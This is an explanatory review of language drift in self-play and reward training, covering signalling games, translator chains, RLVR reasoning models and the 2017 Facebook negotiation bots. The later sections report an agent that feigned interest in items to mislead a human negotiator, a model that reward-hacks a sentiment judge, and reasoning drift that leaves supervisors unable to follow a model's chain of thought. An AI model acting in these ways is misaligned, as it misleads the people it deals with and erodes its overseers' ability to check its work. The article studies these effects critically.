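# Language drift in self-play, and whether staying close to human play protects an agent from exploitation

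## Why a copy of oneself is an unusual partner

In self-play, a program trains with or against copies or earlier versions of itself. This method needs no human games, and it has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. It has worked less well in games where players have to cooperate, because two copies often settle on moves, signals or words that work between them but that nobody else understands. Language drift occurs when such training moves a program's words away from human usage.

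A common remedy is to keep the program close to recorded human play. This may help it work better with ordinary people, and it may also make it harder to exploit. Evidence for one benefit is not evidence for the other. The main test case for both is Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help to win it.

### The basic terms

An agent is a program that observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a move in a game or a word in a conversation. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Self-play applies this to games. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-play as a method in which the agent controls both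 players during training, improves both policies step by step, and then uses the finished policy to play with others.

An imitation policy is trained on records of human play instead of reward. It learns to predict what people did in the situations they faced. This technique is usually called behavioural cloning, and Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, count it among the simplest forms of imitation. The resulting policy plays roughly as people do, including their mistakes, but it can also play worse. According to Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, policies that imitate experts play much worse than the experts in games that require planning far ahead.

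A best response is the policy that scores highest against the other players' fixed policies. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing policy alone. For example, driving on the left is a best response when everyone else drives on the left, and the same holds for the right, so both conventions are equilibria.

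To keep an agent near an imitation policy, one also needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The usual choice is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For an agent's policy π and a reference policy τ it is

D(π‖τ) = Σ π(a) · ln( π(a) / τ(a) ),

where the sum runs over all actions a. Suppose that in some situation people choose action A nine times in ten and action B once in ten, while the agent chooses each half the time. The divergence of the agent from the people is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which comes to 0.51 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Put the people first and the agent second, and the same formula gives 0.37. So the order matters. With the agent first, an agent that always chooses B stands at 2.30 nats, one that always chooses A stands at only 0.11, and one that ever takes an action which people never take stands at infinity.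 This order penalises an agent heavily for doing what people rarely do, and only lightly for dropping some of what they do.

Jacob and colleagues use the measure as a penalty. Their agent maximises its expected reward minus λ · D(π‖τ), where τ is the anchor policy, normally an imitation policy, and λ is the anchor strength. At λ = 0 the agent maximises reward alone, and as λ grows without limit its policy approaches the anchor. Papers on language models usually write β for the same weight.

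### What self-play guarantees

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Each player can guarantee a certain average result, called the value of the game, however well the other plays. In a balanced game, where neither seat has an advantage, the value is zero.

Suppose an agent plays its half of an equilibrium. By definition, its opponent cannot gain more by switching to another policy. Because the payoffs sum to zero, the opponent cannot make the agent lose more either. The agent therefore gets at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one who has studied the agent for years. This is why self-play without human data can be enough for chess or poker. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) state in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that in balanced games, principled self-play converges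 to a policy that does not lose in expectation, whatever the opponent does.

Whether self-play reaches an equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the best response to its latest copy cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Better algorithms avoid this problem. Hedge, for instance, gives more probability to actions that have done well so far, and in two-player zero-sum games the average of its policies over all rounds converges to an equilibrium.

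Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of this ideal. It equals the value of the game minus the policy's average result against its best response. In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, choosing each move a third of the time has exploitability zero. If a player instead chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, so the exploitability is 0.25 points a round.

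The guarantee does not extend to beating weak opponents. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the equal-thirds player only ties on average with someone who always plays rock, even though playing paper would win every time. They also note that exploitability measures only the worst case. A strong chess program with one losing line is therefore exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, even if that line is very hard to find.

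The guarantee also requires that training has reached an equilibrium, which nobody can check directly in a game as large as Go. Timbers and colleagues trained a Go agent by self-play, using the method of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its network won every game against two standard programs, Pachi and GNU Go. They then froze the agent and trained another program solely to beat it, and that program found a highly effective exploit. It steered play towards nearly full boards on which the agent passed, confidently predicting a win, and lost under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given the agent the win, so the exploit depended partly on a quirk of the scoring, but it is still a clear case of an agent that beats respectable opponents despite a serious weakness.

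### Why the guarantee lapses

The argument for the guarantee depends on inferring that the agent cannot lose because the opponent cannot gain. That inference fails when the players share a payoff, because a partner who departs from the equilibrium hurts both. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent picks the move that secures 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the move that leads to 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human errs and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

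An agent and a human can fail to coordinate even when the human makes no mistake. *Student of Games* (2021), a paper on a general game-playing algorithm, notes that equilibria in two-player zero-sum games are interchangeable: one player's half of one equilibrium and the other player's half of another still form an equilibrium. It therefore does not matter which equilibrium training finds. Cooperative games generally lack this property. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) treat a convention as one of several equilibria in a coordination game, and they call two conventions incompatible when a mixture of their halves is not an equilibrium. In their traffic simulation, ten agents moved about a grid and were penalized for collisions. Twenty training runs produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and driving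 on the right. Either convention works well among drivers from the same run, but not when a driver trained on one joins traffic that follows the other.

Adding players also weakens the guarantee, even in a game with no cooperation. In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This doesn't protect the agent when several opponents change strategy together, or when one opponent makes a change that hurts both itself and the agent but benefits a third player.

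### Three objects and three words

Language allows far more conventions than driving does. In one game of a kind the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969, a speaker sees a cup, a key or a ball, each equally often, and says "cup", "key" or "ball". A listener who hears the word but can't see the object picks one of the three, and both score a point if the pick is right. To untrained agents, the words are only three different sounds. *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) explains that any code that gives each object its own word is optimal. With three objects and three words, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 such codes.

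Chance determines which word two copies use for which object. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) describes a simple learning rule in which the speaker keeps a weight for each pairing of object and word, the listener keeps one for each pairing of word and action, and reward strengthens the weights that both have just used. If the speaker says "key" for the cup in an early round and the listener happens to pick the cup, both weights rise. The copies are then more likely to repeat the pairing, and "key" eventually becomes their word for the cup.

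Now replace the listener with a person who speaks English and will not change.

| Agent's word for the cup | for the key | for the ball | Objects right with its copy | Objects right with an English speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cup" | "key" | "ball" | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| "cup" | "ball" | "key" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "ball" | "key" | "cup" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| "key" | "cup" | "ball" | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
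| "key" | "ball" | "cup" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| "ball" | "cup" | "key" | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

If training is equally likely to end at any of the six codes, the agent gets one object in three right on average. The English speaker would do as well by ignoring the agent and guessing, and would do better by guessing with two of the codes.

Separately trained agents are less likely to use the same symbols when the vocabulary is larger. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained speakers and listeners on three landmarks with 20 available symbols, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible codes (20 × 19 × 18). If all of these are equally likely, the chance that an agent's code has its partner's symbol for a given landmark is one in twenty, compared with one in three if there were only three symbols. Agents from separate training runs could not communicate.

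More training does not solve this problem, because every one of these codes earns the maximum reward in self-play and the reward does not indicate which one people use. Bakhtin and colleagues argue more generally that complex games may allow arbitrarily many conventions, of which humans use only a small subset, and that self-play can miss that subset even with infinite computing power. An agent that starts from scratch with a free channel of communication would almost certainly not arrive at English.

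Agents trained by self-play can also develop private conventions in games without words. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and depend on hints. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents by one self-play method, varying only the network's design and the random starting point. The agents averaged 23.97 points out of 25 with their own training partners, but only 2.52 with one another. One agent used a certain colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it to mean "play your second card".

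People also scored poorly with self-play agents. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play with a leading self-play bot, which scored 23.99 with itself. With the club members, it averaged 9.15, and 85% of the games ended early because the team had used up its three permitted errors. The club members were not experts, but that explains only part of the drop, because they averaged 15.75 on the same decks with a bot whose training discouraged arbitrary choices. Later agents have had the same problem. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a cooperative cooking game, self-play agents learned to signal by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, but they stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish when paired with unfamiliar partners. None of the training methods in that comparison solved the problem.

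### Ordinary counterparts and adversaries

An ordinary counterpart is a human who plays as people generally play and does not study the agent's weaknesses, like the people from the board game club. An adversary searches for weaknesses and uses them, like the program that Timbers and colleagues trained against their Go agent. Adversaries can also be human, and in a negotiation or an alliance game, an ordinary counterpart can become an adversary after noticing a weakness.

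An agent can have language drift or be exploitable without having both problems. A bot that copies rock-paper-scissors players who choose rock half the time breaks even with those players but loses to anyone who always plays paper. A bot with a private word code fails with every English speaker, although nobody can profit from its failure.

The two weaknesses therefore call for different tests. A good average score with human players shows that an agent copes with ordinary counterparts. It shows little about how the agent handles adversaries, since most of those players were not looking for a flaw to exploit and had too few games to find one. Testing that requires someone to attack the agent, preferably with many attempts and a reward for success. A remedy for one weakness may also do nothing for the other. Tying both toy bots closely to human data would remove the word code but leave the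 bias toward rock unchanged.

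## What language drift is and what causes it

The agents in the cup, key and ball game began without any language, but most systems meant for conversation first learn English from human text and then train for a reward, such as winning a game. During this second stage, their English can depart from ordinary human usage, which is called language drift. Sentences can become ungrammatical, words can change their meaning, or the agents can come to interpret normal sentences in a way that nobody else would.

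### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, call these structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. In their experiment, a speaker described one of two cartoon scenes, and a listener who saw both had to guess which one it was. The speaker was a neural network that had learned to write captions from a collection of 10,000 scenes with human descriptions. The researchers then tuned it in several ways to earn reward for correct guesses, usually with a listener that was also learning. Finally, they replaced the listener with people.

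Structural drift produces strings that are ungrammatical or very unlikely as English. A speaker tuned on reward alone described one scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. A language model can detect this drift because it gives such strings a very low probability. On the researchers' log scale, where lower means less like English, the original caption writer averaged −8.6 and the tuned speaker averaged −442.

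In semantic drift, the sentence stays grammatical but a word changes its meaning. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. A fluency score probably would not fall much here, since trees and tents are both common subjects. Detecting the change requires comparing the message with the picture, either with a model that estimates how likely a caption is for that picture or by counting the words the message shares with human captions. Even then, the change may not be obvious in an average over many messages. This speaker scored −8.8 on the picture-based measure, not far below the original caption writer's −7.7.

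Pragmatic drift is the hardest to see, because the sentence can be both fluent and true. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target scene. In one test, it chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both the target scene and the alternative. A person could only guess which scene was the target, but the trained listener picked correctly. The speaker and listener had apparently given the caption an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker.

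No score computed from the text can detect this drift, because people wrote every word of the text. The drift appears as a gap between the speaker's success with its training partner and its success with people. As the researchers let more parts of the two networks adapt to each other, success with the training partner rose from 88% to 92% and then 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 90% and then 88%. Measuring the gap is expensive because it requires human listeners, and the gap does not identify the kind of drift. A speaker that had learned its signals from scratch, with no English, also showed a gap, reaching 98% with its partner and 50%, the level of chance, with people.

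*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023), a review of the field, found that most studies measure drift by comparing messages with a reference text or by scoring their fluency. Neither method involves a listener, so most of these studies provide no evidence about pragmatic drift.

### Why the reward leaves meanings free to move

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, explain the cause with a game even smaller than the one with three objects. A speaker sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". A listener reads the message and presses a button. The triangle calls for red and the square for blue. If S is the speaker's policy and L the listener's, the expected reward is

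Σ p(o) · S(m | o) · L(a | m) · R(o, a),

where the sum runs over all observations o, messages m and actions a, and p(o) is the probability of each observation. The reward R depends on what the speaker saw and which button the listener pressed. The message does not appear in it.

If both sides swap the two messages, the speaker sends "push blue" for the triangle, and the listener presses red on reading it. Each term of the sum now appears under the other message, so the total stays the same. The same holds for larger vocabularies, as with the six equally good codes for cup, key and ball. A penalty for long messages would favour some codes, but only because they are shorter. The task reward therefore does nothing to preserve human meanings.

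Jacob, Lewis and Andreas explain why meanings can move even when the agents start from English. In their model, each agent has one adjustable number. The speaker's is the probability that it sends the correct English message, and the listener's is the probability that it acts on the message's English meaning. Training pushes each agent towards whatever the other mostly does, and the agent whose probability is further from 0.5 determines which meanings the pair ends up with. If the two probabilities add up to less than one, the meanings end up swapped. A listener that starts at 0.7 understands English fairly well, but it will unlearn English if the speaker starts at 0.2. If the speaker starts at 0.4, both agents end up using the English meanings.

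Two agents that both start above one half never swap in this game, so competent English does have some protection. Drift has many more chances to start in larger systems, which have thousands of words, because one agent or the other uses some of them badly and its partner may adapt to the mistake instead of correcting it. The reward also depends only on the parts of a sentence that change what the listener does, so it does little to preserve articles and word order. Human word meanings are much more stable. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas point to research in which large populations and frequent use both help words survive, whereas training here involves only two agents.

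Restricting the form of messages does not prevent their meaning from drifting. In a strategy game, the same researchers let the speaker choose only from the 500 most common instructions that human players had written. Every message was therefore proper English, but jointly trained pairs still learned to use instructions in ways that conflicted with their meaning.

If drift comes from the speaker and listener relabelling words together, freezing the listener should reduce it, because a speaker that changes its words alone loses reward. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by retraining four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. Success with people rose for three speakers (from 69% to 75%, 81% to 86%, and 86% to 87%) and fell for the fourth (from 71% to 68%). These results moderately support the explanation, though a speaker can still learn quirks of the frozen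 listener that people don't share.

### Two translators joined by English

The clearest measurements come from Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They connected two translation programs, so that the first translated French into English and the second translated that English into German. Each had been trained separately on translated talks. The researchers then tuned the pair on image captions available in all three languages. The first program's reward depended on the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption, and the second was trained to produce that caption from whatever English it received. Neither program had access to the correct English captions during tuning. The researchers kept these to evaluate the English passed between the programs.

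The two programs are not copies of each other, so this is not strictly self-play. But the relabelling argument still applies, because both programs are trained together for a shared reward.

The scores are in BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the German translator tuned | 27.18 | 22.37 |
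| Both tuned on the German | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with image grounding | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with a language model trained on Wikipedia text | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with that language model and image grounding | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Both, with a language model trained on captions | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Both, with that language model and image grounding | 26.24 | 27.86 |

Joint tuning raised the German score by 8 points and lowered the English score by 15. When the researchers froze the French-to-English program so that the English could not drift (second row), the German score still rose by 6 points, because the second program adapted to captions. Letting the English drift added only 2 more points.

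The remaining English could be bizarre. For a caption about an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first program wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The English omitted the man, yet the second program included him in the German. In another run, "punk" came to mean "child". The first program wrote "punk" for 15 of the 35 captions whose English reference mentioned a child, although nothing in its training data linked the two words. One English message described a punk sitting on "a broken", which the second program correctly translated into German as a child sitting on a rock.

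Lee and colleagues tried two constraints. The first added the English message's probability under a language model to the reward, to encourage fluency. In the second, image grounding, a separate program tried to match the English message to the caption's photograph, and a better match increased the reward.

The language model restored most of the lost English score, but it mainly restored grammar. The researchers measured how often the program produced a word of a given type when the reference contained it. The rate for "to" rose from 22% to 55%, but it barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). Adding the images raised the rate for verbs to 26% and for adjectives to 33%. Programs tuned with the language model alone scored slightly better on fluency than those that also had the images, but their English was further from the reference,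 which is direct evidence that a fluency score can miss lost meaning. Swaps like the "punk" one still occurred occasionally with the language model alone, but the researchers found none after adding images.

Even the best combination left the English slightly below its starting score of 27.18. Every constraint improved the German, which is surprising because restricting the channel might be expected to lower performance. Here, the restriction kept the first program from drifting into codes that the second could barely interpret. The finding shows that high reward does not have to come with drift. It does not establish that human language is always the better channel, because the networks were small and each result is an average over three runs.

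### Drift without a partner

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they give an answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and reward only the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask what this does to the language of the reasoning. ("RLVR" stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward.)

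A reasoning model both writes and reads its own notes, so training updates the writer and the reader together. The relabelling argument therefore still applies. A model may write "the cost of the dog" for the cost of grooming the dog, as long as it interprets the phrase that way when it computes the answer. An agent in self-play must remain intelligible to its partner, but a reasoning model need not be intelligible to anyone else, and some models may earn their reward without using the written reasoning at all. In a game, a person who can't follow the agent's words plays badly with it, while a supervisor who can't follow a model's reasoning can no longer check how it reached its answer.

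Sullivan and Koller define drift as the expected KL divergence from human language to the model,

LD(π) = E[ D( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write, and π is the model's. Nobody can compute P, but one can prove things about it. They offer three theorems.

First, training on final answers puts no upper limit on drift. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human chain of thought possible and then gives the correct answer. As this policy gets more weight, the reward rises or stays level, while the divergence grows without bound.

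Second, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict fixed example texts, can cause only a finite amount of drift. As long as the model's fit to the examples never gets worse, its distance from them is limited, and the examples themselves are a fixed distance from human language. The limit in the proof can still be large, because one of its factors is the largest ratio of a text's probability in human language to its probability in the training data, which can be enormous.

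By the third theorem, for any limit on drift, there is a looser limit that permits a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller think this suggests that developers can't make reasoning easier to monitor without harming performance.

### How much the third theorem proves

The proof relies on the fact that a model must always give the likeliest correct answer to earn the maximum. People sometimes give other answers, and by the definition, a model that never does something people occasionally do is infinitely far from human language.

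Suppose people solve a certain problem correctly nine times in ten, and a model copies whole solutions from people, word for word, but chooses correct ones more often than people do. If the model is right 99% of the time, its drift is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.01), or about 0.14 nats. The drift rises to 0.37 nats at 99.9% accuracy, 1.06 at 99.9999%, and infinity at 100%. All of this drift comes from the change in accuracy, because every sentence is still one that a person wrote, with its usual meaning.

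Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They note that the answers alone can account for the whole divergence, but they still call this drift. Their example is a problem that people nearly always get wrong. If a model kept the human reasoning and attached the right answer to it, the reasoning would no longer mean what it did. That is fair when the model keeps the human reasoning. But a model could also solve the problem with new reasoning in plain English, as a mathematician does when finding a new proof, and the definition would count that as drift even though the language hasn't changed.

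The theorem also doesn't show how much reward is lost under a given limit, as Sullivan and Koller acknowledge, and they have not yet tested it by experiment. In the example above the loss is trivial, since an error rate of one in a million corresponds to about one nat. But they cite DeepSeek's R1 project, where a reward for keeping to one language made the reasoning more readable and lowered performance. Lee and colleagues' translators, by contrast, performed better under a similar constraint. The effect of readable reasoning on performance therefore has to be measured.

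### What happened on unfamiliar tasks

Their experiments address a different claim, that drift appears when the task is new to the model. They trained three small models (Llama and Gemma with about 1 billion parameters each, Qwen with 1.5 billion) on GSM8K, a collection of school math problems. For each model, they did five runs of reinforcement learning on answers and five separate runs of supervised training on worked solutions.

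The task was largely new for Llama and Gemma. Before training, their accuracy was at most 6%, even counting only their first answer. Qwen could already solve 41% by that measure, but it kept writing further problems instead of stopping, so much of its improvement was learning to stop.

To measure drift, the researchers cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked three other language models to guess its answer from the partial reasoning, without seeing the problem. The reasoning is legible if these models can guess the answer. The last two columns show the area between the legibility curves of the two kinds of training. A negative number means the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after the other kind.

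| Model | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised training | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, versions of similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. A second test replaced the readers with models from other runs of the same training. For Llama and Gemma, models from different reinforcement-learning runs understood one another less well than models from different supervised runs did. Each reinforcement-learning run therefore seems to have drifted in its own way, much as separate self-play runs settle on different conventions. The researchers also checked whether the models used their chains of thought, and found that replacing one with a chain of thought from another problem made the original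 answer less likely.

The evidence is still thin. It comes from one dataset, and the only model to which that dataset was familiar is also the strongest and comes from a different developer, so those differences could also explain the result. Legibility is also an indirect measure, because it is harder to guess the answer from reasoning that leaves the deciding calculation until last, even when the English is normal. The printed examples are mostly readable. They are wordy and sometimes mislabel a quantity, but they are much easier to follow than the garbled reasoning that evaluators have seen in some leading models.

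*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closest to the original model, while supervised training can end arbitrarily far from it. This is compatible with Sullivan and Koller's theorems, which concern how far training could move a model from human language, because *RL's Razor* examines how far training usually moves a model from its starting point. When a model can solve a task with what it already knows, the nearest solution involves little new language, which would explain why Qwen's reasoning stayed legible.

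### Two directions of divergence

Sullivan and Koller measure divergence from human language to the model, but developers who use a KL penalty in training normally measure it in the other direction. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) sets out the standard objective, which has the same form as the penalty introduced earlier, with the agent first, and averages over texts that the model writes. This is convenient because training already produces those texts, whereas the opposite direction requires samples from the reference.

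A bad model of English might write like a person half the time and otherwise print a single string of gibberish that people would produce once in a billion texts. Another bad model might always write the same ordinary sentence, which people write a tenth of the time in the same situation.

| | From human to model | From model to human |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish half the time | 0.69 nats | 9.67 nats |
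| One stock sentence | infinite | 2.30 nats |

Measured from human to model, the divergence averages over what people write, so it penalizes a model for dropping anything people do but barely penalizes strange additions. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) shows that supervised fine-tuning works in this direction, which is why a fine-tuned model cannot abandon the language of its examples. Measured from model to human, the divergence heavily penalizes actions people rarely take and only lightly penalizes dropping common ones, as the earlier example with actions A and B showed. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, points out that this direction adds no penalty for the omission itself. The only penalty comes from the extra probability the model places on what remains.

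Because of this, the third theorem does not carry over to the penalty that developers use. In the example where people are right nine times in ten, a model that copies only their correct solutions is infinitely far from them in Sullivan and Koller's direction, but only ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, away in the direction of the training penalty. Even if people solved the problem once in a million attempts, the distance would be 13.8 nats. A finite budget measured this way can therefore allow a perfect score, although training may not find those rare correct solutions.

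Pragmatic drift can still occur under the usual penalty. If people would write any of five true captions with equal probability, a speaker that always chooses a particular one incurs a penalty of at most ln 5, or 1.6 nats, and its choice can carry a private message. In the picture game, a penalty of this general kind brought the "camping" speaker's fluency score from −442 back to about −12. Its success rate with people rose only from 62% to 69%, still below the 78% achieved by the original caption writer, which had never trained for the game.

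### What does not count as drift

Some odd language has other causes. Sullivan and Koller mention work in which researchers prompted models to compress text into a form that models can read but people can't. The models wrote this way because the prompt asked them to, not because a reward had changed their language. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixing languages counts as drift. DeepSeek's R1-Zero switched between English and Chinese in its reasoning, but bilingual people do that too, and the words may keep their normal meanings.

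Repetition is harder to classify. A model rewarded by an automatic judge of sentiment can learn to print one token over and over because the judge scores it highly. Sullivan and Koller treat this as reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in how the reward is computed, rather than drift. Lazaridou and colleagues count "camping camping" as structural drift, and the same string can be both. It is useful to call repetition drift only when a partner, or the model itself, goes on to use the repeated words as a message, because otherwise the words are not functioning as language.

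Lying in normal English is not drift either. A negotiator may claim to want the hat in order to give it up later for something better, but the lie works only if the other side understands "hat" and "want" in the ordinary way. Deception therefore relies on the shared meanings that drift changes. The same reward can encourage both, and popular accounts of the 2017 negotiation bots have often confused them.

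## Deception and drift in the negotiation bots of 2017

In June 2017, Facebook's AI laboratory published its work on programs that bargained with people in written English. The researchers wrote that the programs had learned to deceive, and newspapers later reported that Facebook had shut them down for inventing a language. These claims concern different training runs. The agents drifted away from English when both agents in a pair were learning. The agents that deceived had trained or planned against a fixed model of human bargaining, and they wrote readable English.

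### Dividing books, hats and balls

In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), two players divided five to seven items (books, hats and balls). Each player had private values for the three types of item, and the whole pool was worth 10 points to each. Both players valued some of the same items, so they could not both score 10. They exchanged messages until one declared a deal, and then each separately entered who would get what. Both scored zero if their entries differed or if they gave up, which they could do after ten turns.

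The researchers collected 5,808 dialogues between pairs of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The pairs reached a deal in 80.1% of games and averaged 6.0 points.

The simplest agent was an imitation policy, a neural network that learned to predict each word of the human dialogues from the player's values and the conversation so far, and then the final division. It wrote fluently but gave in too easily. When it talked with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages appeared word for word in the human dialogues.

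The researchers tried to improve this agent in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated with another copy of the imitation policy and received its own score as the reward. The other, called rollouts, left the network unchanged and added planning. Before each message, the agent drew ten candidates from its network, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the candidate with the highest average score. It could simulate both sides because the network had learned to predict both players' words. A fourth agent combined the two methods.

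### The drift came from joint learning

Lewis and colleagues first let both agents learn, and the agents' language diverged from human usage. *Deal of No Deal?*, Lewis's slides for a talk about the project, includes the exchange that later became famous. One agent kept writing variations on "balls have zero to me to me to me", and the other answered with strings such as "i can i i everything else" and a row of dots.

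It is unclear how much these strings communicated. A Facebook spokesperson said that such conversations sometimes still ended in a deal, according to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an article from The Atlantic. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested that repeating a word five times might mean wanting five copies of an item, but he offered this as an illustration, not a translation of the exchange. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), was willing to call the system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but he doubted that it had the words, phrases and sentence structure of a human language.

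The researchers froze the partner as the original imitation policy, so it kept reading messages as English. They also gave the learning agent one round of ordinary training on the human dialogues after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The paper does not test the two changes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

With both in place, the agent stayed close to human English. Its perplexity on human messages rose only from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower number means better prediction. Part of the rise may reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English, since an agent that refuses more offers will predict human replies less well.

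### The deception was in plain English

The paper's example of deception comes from the agent that used both reinforcement learning and rollouts. In that example, the pool held four books, two hats and one ball.

| | Each book | Each hat | The ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Value to the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent began by offering the ball in exchange for everything else, which would have given the agent 10 points and the person 2. The person refused, falsely claiming that the ball was worth nothing to them. The agent then asked for only the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted, so the agent scored 10 and the person 6.

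Asking for the books had made the agent appear to want them, so giving them up looked like a concession even though they were worth nothing to it. Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases like this and conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. They also explain why training for reward might encourage deception. People in the data were mostly honest, so an agent that imitates them gives a deceptive message a low probability, but an agent that looks for high scores will choose the message if it raises the score.

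The example is weaker evidence than it first appears. The books were worthless to the agent, so it would have scored 10 with or without them and had no reason to leave them out of its first demand. It may have been trying to mislead the person, or it may have been indifferent. Asking for the books may also have gained it nothing. The final deal gave the two players 16 points together, the most that any division could, and the person might have accepted it at once. The paper does not count these cases or compare their frequency with the imitation policy's. The slides use more cautious wording, calling the models "apparently deliberately deceptive".

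Whatever the agent's reasons, the person understood every message, so the language in this exchange had not drifted.

### Gains that people did not concede

The researchers tested all four agents on new scenarios, against the imitation policy and against people on Mechanical Turk who had been told that their partner was human. In each pair of scores below, the agent's comes first. Games without a deal count as zero, except in the last column.

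| Agent | Score against the imitation policy | Deals | Score against people | Deals | Agent's points per deal with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 6.4 |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 7.1 |
| Both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 8.0 |

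Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score against the imitation policy from 5.4 to 7.1 but lowered its score against people from 4.7 to 4.3. The combined agent was the only one to outscore its human partners, by 4.6 to 4.2. It scored no higher than the imitation agent had, and came out ahead because people scored less against it than the 5.8 they averaged against the imitation agent.

According to the paper, pursuing the goal also worked better than imitation when the agents negotiated with people. Every goal-based method did improve the margin between the agent's score and the person's. But the agents had trained to maximise their own points, and only the method that used rollouts alone earned more points than imitation. The table has no margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

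The combined agent averaged less than the imitation agent because it reached too few deals with people. At 8.0 points per deal, it needed a deal in 59% of its games to match the imitation agent's average, and it reached one in 57.2%. If it had reached deals with people as often as it did with the imitation policy, it would have averaged about 7.6 points per game.

Lewis and colleagues attribute the lost deals to aggressive bargaining. Their agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the imitation policy than on people, who often preferred zero points to giving in. In one conversation on the slides, an agent wrote "I will take the balls and hat" four times. The person asked whether it was reading their messages, and the game ended without a deal.

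A simulated partner can make persistence look more effective than it is. Suppose a demand is worth 8 points, and the partner has a 30% chance of accepting it each time, whatever has happened before. An agent that makes the demand up to five times succeeds 83% of the time and averages 6.7 points. If people also accept 30% of the time at first but leave when the agent repeats itself, the same agent averages 2.4 points. The real imitation policy did take earlier messages into account, but it was presumably trained on few conversations in which somebody made the same demand four times, so it had little basis for predicting what people would do next.

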